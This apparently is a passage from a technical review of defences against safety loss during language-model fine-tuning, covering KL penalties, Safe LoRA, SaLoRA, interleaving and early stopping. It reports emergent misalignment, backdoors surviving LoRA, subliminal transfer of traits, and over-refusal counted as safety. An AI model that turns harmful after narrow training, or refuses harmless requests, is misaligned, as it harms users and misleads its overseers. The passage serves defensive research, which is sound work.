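They set $\beta_{min}$ to 0.1 and $\beta_{max}$ to 0.9. When the score is 0, the SFT loss has a weight of 0.9 and the KL penalty a weight of 0.1. A score of 0.5 weights them equally. A score of 1 gives the SFT loss a weight of 0.1 and the KL penalty a weight of 0.9, so the model learns little from that batch. The developer can also average the score over recent steps to avoid sudden jumps.

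The score can come from a linear classifier or a separate language model. The classifier uses the original model's activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Given one harmful and one harmless request, such classifiers ranked the harmful one higher more than 90% of the time. The separate language model grades the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. The classifier adds almost no training time, and the separate model adds about 18%.

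The table shows results after fine-tuning on GSM8K. "Harmful" is the share of the 300 harmful requests that got a harmful answer. The original rates come from another experiment in the same paper.

| Model | Harmful: original | Harmful: SFT | Harmful: adaptive penalty | Maths: original | Maths: SFT | Maths: adaptive penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.4% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 86.7% | 65.8% | 69.6% |
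| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.3% | 12.3% | 2.7% | 79.4% | 73.6% | 77.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.0% | 10.7% | 1.0% | 72.6% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 14.3% | 11.7% | 89.2% | 74.1% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.7% | 14.0% | 13.3% | 64.7% | 66.6% | 70.2% |

The penalty cut the rate of harmful answers by about 10 percentage points in Phi and the two Llama models, but by less than 3 points in the Qwen models. Even with the penalty, Phi gave far more harmful answers than before training. Small differences are unreliable here, since the paper reports that Qwen2.5-3B's rate before training was 8.7% in one experiment and 4.3% in another, with 300 requests in each.

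The results don't show that varying the penalty helps on harmless data. Maths problems should get a safety score near 0, which would leave the penalty close to its minimum throughout training. A constant weak penalty might therefore have worked just as well, but Goel and colleagues tested constant weights only on harmful data. They did compare the adaptive penalty with constrained SFT, which limits change most strongly in the first few tokens of an answer. Constrained SFT led to more harmful answers in every model, but by only 0.3 to 1 point in three of them.

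It is also unclear which changes the method penalises most. The main equations use the divergence from the tuned model to the original, which is largest when the tuned model starts doing something new. The appendix on storing the original model's outputs uses the opposite direction, which puts more weight on losing old behaviour.

### When fine-tuning increases refusals

SaLoRA did better in tests that Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran for their survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*. They sent Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct 100 harmful requests before and after training it for one epoch on 5,000 harmless examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The model refused 82% of the requests before training, 95% after training with plain LoRA and 99% after training with SaLoRA. Qwen3-4B-Instruct refused 100% before training and 99% after training with either method.

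This result is weak support for Li and colleagues' conclusion that SaLoRA can preserve safety, because plain LoRA caused no loss of refusals for SaLoRA to prevent. The difference between 95% and 99% is four answers, which could easily be chance.

It isn't clear that the rise from 82% to 99% was an improvement either, because the test included no harmless requests. Suppose the original model refused 5% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. If it still refused 5% after training, the rise would be a real gain in safety. If it refused 40%, much of the rise would come from excessive refusal, which Xie and colleagues saw after safety training.

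Alpaca examples seem less likely to teach needless refusals, because their answers mostly do what the user asks. That makes the rise harder to explain and gives another reason to run the missing test. The result also depends on the choice of harmful requests. Elsewhere in the survey, the same Llama model refused 74% of another set of 50 requests before any fine-tuning, and at most 2% of a set of jailbreak prompts.

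A refusal rate can also understate how safe a model is. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used one automated judge to decide whether a model had complied with a harmful request and another to decide whether the answer was harmful. Models trained on Alpaca complied more often than they gave harmful answers, so some of the answers that counted as compliance were harmless. Before training, Llama may also have given harmless answers to some of the 18 requests it didn't refuse. If so, replacing those answers with refusals made the model less informative and no safer.

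### Measuring safety together with capability

Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that researchers should first choose fine-tuning settings as a developer would, by how well the model learns the new task, and then measure safety. Studies of Safe LoRA and SaLoRA used different layers, ranks, learning rates, numbers of epochs, harmful questions and judges. Without a common standard for how much the model should learn, a method can look safe because it hardly trained the model.

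They fine-tuned the models on four tasks with checkable answers and compared LoRA with Safe LoRA. They picked the most accurate checkpoint for LoRA, and both the most accurate and the safest checkpoints for Safe LoRA. Each cell below gives task accuracy, then the share of harmful answers.

| Model and task | Original | LoRA | Safe LoRA, most accurate | Safe LoRA, safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 45.9% / 5.1% | 68.5% / 6.9% | 67.8% / 3.2% | 49.7% / 2.5% |
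| Llama-3.1-8B, science | 48.1% / 5.1% | 74.1% / 3.6% | 69.9% / 6.7% | 67.7% / 3.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 44.4% / 6.8% | 76.8% / 7.0% | 81.6% / 5.9% | 71.0% / 5.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, science | 23.7% / 6.8% | 77.7% / 5.7% | 75.9% / 9.7% | 67.8% / 6.6% |

On GSM8K, the safest Llama checkpoint lost most of the improvement from LoRA. The most accurate one kept nearly all of it and still gave less than half as many harmful answers as LoRA, so it is much stronger evidence for Safe LoRA. On the science questions, the most accurate Safe LoRA checkpoints were worse than LoRA on both accuracy and harmfulness, for both models. The results for the safest checkpoints also somewhat understate their harmfulness, because choosing the lowest of many scores tends to select checkpoints that scored low partly by chance.

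A fine-tuned model can also fail a safety test because it has lost the ability to hold a conversation. Two of the tasks required answers of a single letter or word. After training on them, some models gave similar answers to harmful requests, and the automated judge called many of these meaningless replies unsafe. In Qwen3-4B, training on multiple-choice science questions with LoRA apparently raised the share of harmful answers from 27.0% to 48.7%. The most accurate Safe LoRA checkpoint had 5.8%, but much of that difference may come from more coherent answers rather than safer ones. Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore recommend always measuring the perplexity of the answers under another language model, because incoherent text has high perplexity.

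The results also depended on the test prompts. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B gave fewer harmful answers than the original model on one set of prompts and more on another.

By this standard, the evidence for the adaptive KL penalty is weak. Training on maths made four of the five models worse at maths, with or without the penalty, so a developer would have kept the original model. The paper's stated settings were 20 epochs at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, and a shorter run or a lower learning rate might have avoided both the loss of accuracy and some of the loss of safety. The survey's test of SaLoRA reports no score for the Alpaca training, so the model that refused 99% of harmful requests may have learned less than the one that refused 95%.

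GuardSpace does better. On harmless GSM8K data, it improved accuracy about as much as LoRA did and gave far fewer unsafe answers. But accuracy didn't improve in every setting. When Zhang and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B on GSM8K with some unsafe examples mixed in, its accuracy fell from 77.2% to 70.2% with GuardSpace, and every other method also left it below the original. They didn't report how often the models refused harmless requests. In principle, GuardSpace should add few such refusals, since it is designed to preserve the model's original response to harmful prompts rather than strengthen refusal, but this needs testing.

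Preserving a model's original behaviour is useful only if that behaviour was good. Some models already contain a backdoor, a hidden trigger that produces an attacker's chosen answer. In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen (2026) note that LoRA training on clean data often leaves the backdoor in place, while full fine-tuning can partly overwrite it. They attribute this mainly to LoRA's updates being too weak and poorly aligned with the new task, not to their low rank.

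## Limiting broad misbehaviour learned from narrow training data

Fine-tuning can also cause misbehaviour that doesn't appear in the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained chat models to write code with security flaws. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models, especially GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, then also gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions. Training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational, didn't have this effect. The educational control suggests that the flaws themselves mattered less than whether the example answers harmed the user.

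Refusal rates can miss this problem almost entirely. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o. The model refused 98.1% of harmful requests after training on insecure code, compared with 99.0% after training on secure code. But on eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, 7.5% of the insecure-code model's answers were misaligned, compared with 0.2% of the secure-code model's.

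The rate depends heavily on the test. Betley and colleagues chose those eight questions because they produced interesting behaviour. They found a rate of about 20% on them, but only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Another language model usually grades the answers, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that changing the judge or threshold substantially shifts the rate for the same answers.

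### Low rank doesn't prevent it

Turner and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment with rank-1 LoRA. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) reports that this worked consistently in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters, with adapters in only a few layers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes the effect as robust across fine-tuning methods, even with a single rank-1 adapter. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports the effect with one adapter and with adapters throughout the model, but finds it highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data.

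A likely reason is that broad misalignment doesn't need a complicated update. Researchers have found single directions in a model's activations that increase or reduce misaligned behaviour, and a rank-1 update can push a layer's output along one such direction. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used the same kind of argument when they taught refusals at rank 1. A low-rank update can still teach a model to harm its users, even though it may preserve most of the model's mathematical ability.

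The experiments on open models described below all used LoRA, so they can't show whether full fine-tuning causes more or less emergent misalignment than LoRA for the same amount learned.

### Why the broad change is easier to learn

One explanation for the broad misbehaviour is that the model forgets its safety training. Kaczér and colleagues found some support for this in Qwen2.5-7B, where fine-tuning even on secure code raised the share of misaligned answers from 0.1% to 1.3%. But insecure code raised it to 4.0%, and GPT-4o kept nearly all its refusals, so forgetting is probably only part of the cause.

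Soligo and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*. Two rules fit a dataset of harmful medical advice equally well: give harmful advice, or give it only about medicine. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) summarise the finding in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* by saying that the broader rule is more efficient and more stable. It fits the data with a smaller change to the weights.

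A toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose a layer receives two numbers for each question. The first is 2 if the user wants advice, and the second is 1 if the topic is medicine. A medical question is then (2, 1) and a financial question is (2, 0). The harmfulness of the answer is the dot product of these numbers with two weights. The weights start at zero, and training adjusts them until the harmfulness is 1 on medical questions.

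The weights (0, 1) would produce a harmfulness of 1 on medical questions without affecting financial advice. But gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to the input, (2, 1), so it ends at (0.4, 0.2). Harmfulness is then 1 on medical questions and 0.8 on financial ones. This solution is also closer to the starting weights, at a distance of 0.45 instead of 1.

Soligo and colleagues trained a narrowly misaligned model by adding a KL penalty to the loss. However, Kaczér and colleagues report that this model had a higher training loss than the broadly misaligned one, and that a little more training without the penalty made it broadly misaligned.

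The toy model can also reproduce this. Suppose a penalty holds the weights at (0, 0.8), so harmfulness is 0.8 on medical questions and 0 on financial ones. If training then continues without the penalty, it closes the remaining gap by moving the weights along (2, 1) again, to (0.08, 0.84), and harmfulness on financial questions rises to 0.16. A developer who relies on such a penalty would therefore have to keep it for any later training on similar data.

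### Stopping early and taking smaller steps

Schreiber and Goldstein argue that emergent misalignment mostly comes from training for too long. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on 5,400 examples of insecure code for one epoch, and trained the same models on secure code for comparison. They used LoRA at rank 32, with two seeds for all but one model. Each model then completed 240 sentences three times, and another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10. They counted a model as misaligned if the insecure version scored significantly lower than the secure one.

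Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned with both seeds, and three other models did with one. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that only models with more than 200 billion parameters become misaligned consistently. This can't be a general threshold, because Turner and colleagues saw the effect in far smaller models fine-tuned on other data.

Each of the seven misaligned runs was measured at the last checkpoint where its difference from the secure version wasn't significant. By then, the models had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task on average, and at least 90% in five of the seven runs. DeepSeek-V3.1 reached this point after 8 of about 40 steps with both seeds.

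These checkpoints may be less safe than they appear, because a difference can be large without being statistically significant. At the end of training, a 1.34-point gap in one run of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base wasn't significant, while a smaller 1.02-point gap in Qwen3-235B was significant. An equivalence test like the one Alderete and colleagues used would be more convincing. Eight steps cover only about 1,000 of the 5,400 examples, so a developer would be unlikely to stop there without testing for misalignment.

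Early stopping can also hide misalignment without preventing it. Schreiber and Goldstein tried system prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour, such as one telling the model to be evil. Under three of these prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43 to 48% of the time, compared with 52 to 53% for the fully trained version and 21 to 27% for the secure version. Early stopping worked better for DeepSeek-V3.1. Under the "evil" prompt, its early-stopped version gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, compared with 74% for the fully trained version and 36% for the secure one.

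Early stopping didn't work for models trained on reckless medical advice. All 12 became misaligned before completing 90% of the improvement in training loss, and on average after only 39%. This is partly because the test questions are about human safety, which bad medical advice directly concerns. But Zhang and colleagues also found that misalignment generally rose as training loss fell. When they trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, no run was clearly better aligned at an equal or lower loss.

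Insecure code may be the easier case because writing code is so different from answering questions. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained Qwen2.5-14B on harmful answers in 12 combinations of topic (medicine, finance or sport) and task (advice, tutoring, critique or summarising). Misalignment spread more strongly to prompts with the same task than to prompts with the same topic. A model trained on bad medical advice is therefore more likely to give bad financial advice than to write a misleading summary of a medical article. Testing that model mostly with requests for advice could overstate how broad the misalignment is, while leaving out such requests could miss it.

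Askin and colleagues also brought misalignment close to zero by training the models further on good answers from almost any of the 12 combinations. *An Emergent Mirage* gives a reason for caution, as its models at first recovered after only a few good examples largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. Once the lengths matched, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

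Developers who can't choose among checkpoints can lower the learning rate instead. OpenAI's service returned only the final version of GPT-4o, so Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the training at 0.03 times the default rate. The gap between the insecure and secure versions fell by 76.5%, from 2.38 to 0.56 points, and the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the coding task. This fits Rofin and colleagues' finding that small steps disturb a model's features less. However, it is a single result on insecure code, and Zhang and colleagues' experiments suggest that smaller steps may help less with harmful advice.

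### Penalties and interleaved data

Kaczér and colleagues looked for defences that a company could apply to every customer's fine-tuning job. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA at rank 32 on insecure code and on subtly harmful answers about law, medicine and security, and compared four methods:

- **KL penalty.** This is measured on the training data and has a weight of 0.1.
- **LDIFS.** This penalises changes in the model's internal activations. If $x_\theta$ is a list of the activations in every fifth layer and $x_{\theta_0}$ is the same list for the original model, the loss is

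$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{SFT} + \lambda\,\lVert x_\theta - x_{\theta_0}\rVert_2^2$$

- **Safe LoRA.** This projects the finished update onto the alignment direction where the two differ too much.
- **Interleaving.** This mixes in harmless examples from a general instruction dataset, equal to 5% of the training data.

The first figure in each table cell is the share of misaligned answers to general questions, which a good defence should reduce. The second is the share of misaligned answers to questions like those in the training data. If that share falls too, the defence has also stopped the model from learning the behaviour in that data.

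| Defence | Code | Law | Medicine | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% / 51.6% | 25.3% / 22.7% | 19.8% / 51.7% | 26.3% / 16.8% |
| KL penalty | 0.4% / 25.7% | 2.2% / 8.7% | 1.6% / 35.8% | 2.0% / 6.6% |
| LDIFS | 3.6% / 53.0% | 26.8% / 22.0% | 20.2% / 51.3% | 24.4% / 17.7% |
| Safe LoRA | 2.2% / 33.7% | 19.7% / 9.6% | 5.8% / 33.1% | 15.6% / 5.6% |
| Interleaving | 0.6% / 51.7% | 2.3% / 21.2% | 4.4% / 52.0% | 1.4% / 17.2% |

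The KL penalty and interleaving both removed most of the broad misalignment. With interleaving, the model still learned its training data about as well as before, but the KL penalty cut that learning by between a third and two thirds. A weaker penalty may be enough in some cases, since a weight of 0.01 on code reduced broad misalignment to 1.1% without reducing what the model learned.

LDIFS made almost no difference at any of the weights tested, from 0.01 to 1. Even the largest weight didn't restrict learning, so the penalty may have been too weak. The result is therefore only weak evidence about whether penalising activations could work. Safe LoRA helped most with medicine, but it reduced learning on all four datasets.

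A company also needs a defence that still lets models learn harmless tasks. To test this, Kaczér and colleagues trained models on arithmetic with swapped operators, where a plus sign might mean multiplication. Models given ordinary fine-tuning solved 30 to 38% of the problems, and those trained with interleaving, LDIFS or Safe LoRA did about as well in most cases. Models trained with a KL penalty of 0.1 solved at most 1%, although they could still learn ordinary arithmetic.

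The penalty conflicts with this task because the correct answers are ones that the original model considers very unlikely. Let $y$ be the distribution that gives the example answer a probability of 1, and $p_0$ the original model's distribution. If the penalty uses the divergence from the original model to the tuned one, with weight $\lambda$, the distribution that minimises the total loss is

$$q = \frac{y + \lambda p_0}{1+\lambda}$$

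Suppose the original model gives the new answer a probability of 0.001. Tuning can raise that probability to at most about 0.5 with a weight of 1, and about 0.09 with a weight of 10. On ordinary arithmetic, the original model already favours the correct answer, so reducing one part of the loss mostly reduces the other too.

This conflict doesn't fully explain the failure. At a weight of 0.1, the formula gives the new answer a probability of 0.91, and reversing the divergence would give about 0.97, so the model should eventually have learned much of the task. Perhaps one epoch was too short, or the software scaled the two parts of the loss so that the penalty's effective weight was above 0.1.

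The KL penalty did not hurt performance on a more realistic task, answering questions about texts in Faroese. The model scored 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it, up from zero before training. The answers are passages from the text, so the model may mainly have had to learn the expected answer format, which would conflict less with its existing predictions.

Interleaving sometimes makes answers less coherent. On the security data, incoherent answers to general questions rose from 19.4% to 26.1%. In later experiments on Qwen2.5-32B, Kaczér and colleagues also tried interleaving on-policy examples. On all four datasets, this produced fewer incoherent answers than ordinary interleaving (0.1 to 4.3%, compared with 6.4 to 8.3%) and similar misalignment. With either version, about 11% of the larger model's general answers were still misaligned on the medical data, down from 35%. Most of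 these scores come from single runs.

### A KL penalty that decays during training

A penalty could also be strong at first and then fade, so that the model is free to learn the task later. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested such a penalty against subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model through data that seem unrelated to the trait. For example, a teacher instructed to love owls writes sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers becomes more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal.

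Their penalty uses the divergence from the original model to the tuned one on the training answers. If $t$ is the fraction of training completed, its weight over three epochs is

$$\lambda(t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } t \le \tfrac{1}{3} \\[4pt] \tfrac{3}{2}(1-t) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The weight stays at 1 for the first epoch, falls to 0.5 by the end of the second, and reaches 0 at the end of the third.

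The experiments covered five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using three seeds. When the teacher wrote solutions to maths problems, ordinary fine-tuning raised the models' probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal by an average of 3.3 percentage points. The decaying penalty reduced this increase to 0.9 points. Maths accuracy rose by 22.2 points with the penalty and 23.0 without it, though the penalty reduced Llama-3-8B's improvement by about 7 points. Early stopping based on validation loss didn't prevent the models from acquiring the traits.

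In a further experiment, the researchers trained only the 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths solutions written in French, then tested it with questions in English. Before this training, the model's maths accuracy was 29.3%, and a language detector classed 5.5% of its answers as French.

| KL penalty | Answers in French | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 59.1% |
| Decaying | 5.5% | 51.8% |
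| First epoch only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
| Constant | 4.3% | 38.2% |
| Last epoch only | 39.1% | 42.0% |

Applying the penalty only during the first epoch protected the model nearly as well as the decaying penalty and gave better maths results. The French figures are averages over the whole run, which favours schedules that start with a penalty. But the overall average was 7.3%, so even if the model answered only in English during the first epoch, French averaged no more than about 11% over the other two.

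Yanagisawa and colleagues' results seem to conflict with Soligo and colleagues' finding that protection fades soon after the penalty is removed. Yanagisawa and colleagues don't identify why their method works, so it is hard to say which result would apply to a new case. A preference for owls or for French may also behave differently from misalignment, which they could not reliably pass from teacher to student. Their results are therefore only weak evidence that a decaying penalty would prevent emergent misalignment, and Soligo and colleagues' finding is a reason to doubt that it would.

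Askin and colleagues transferred misalignment from a teacher model to a student through harmless prompts, in models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. This happened even when the student wrote its own answers and the teacher only supplied probabilities for the tokens in them. The effect was stronger than when the student learned from the teacher's answers by supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Training a model on its own outputs can reduce forgetting, but it doesn't protect the model from a misaligned teacher.
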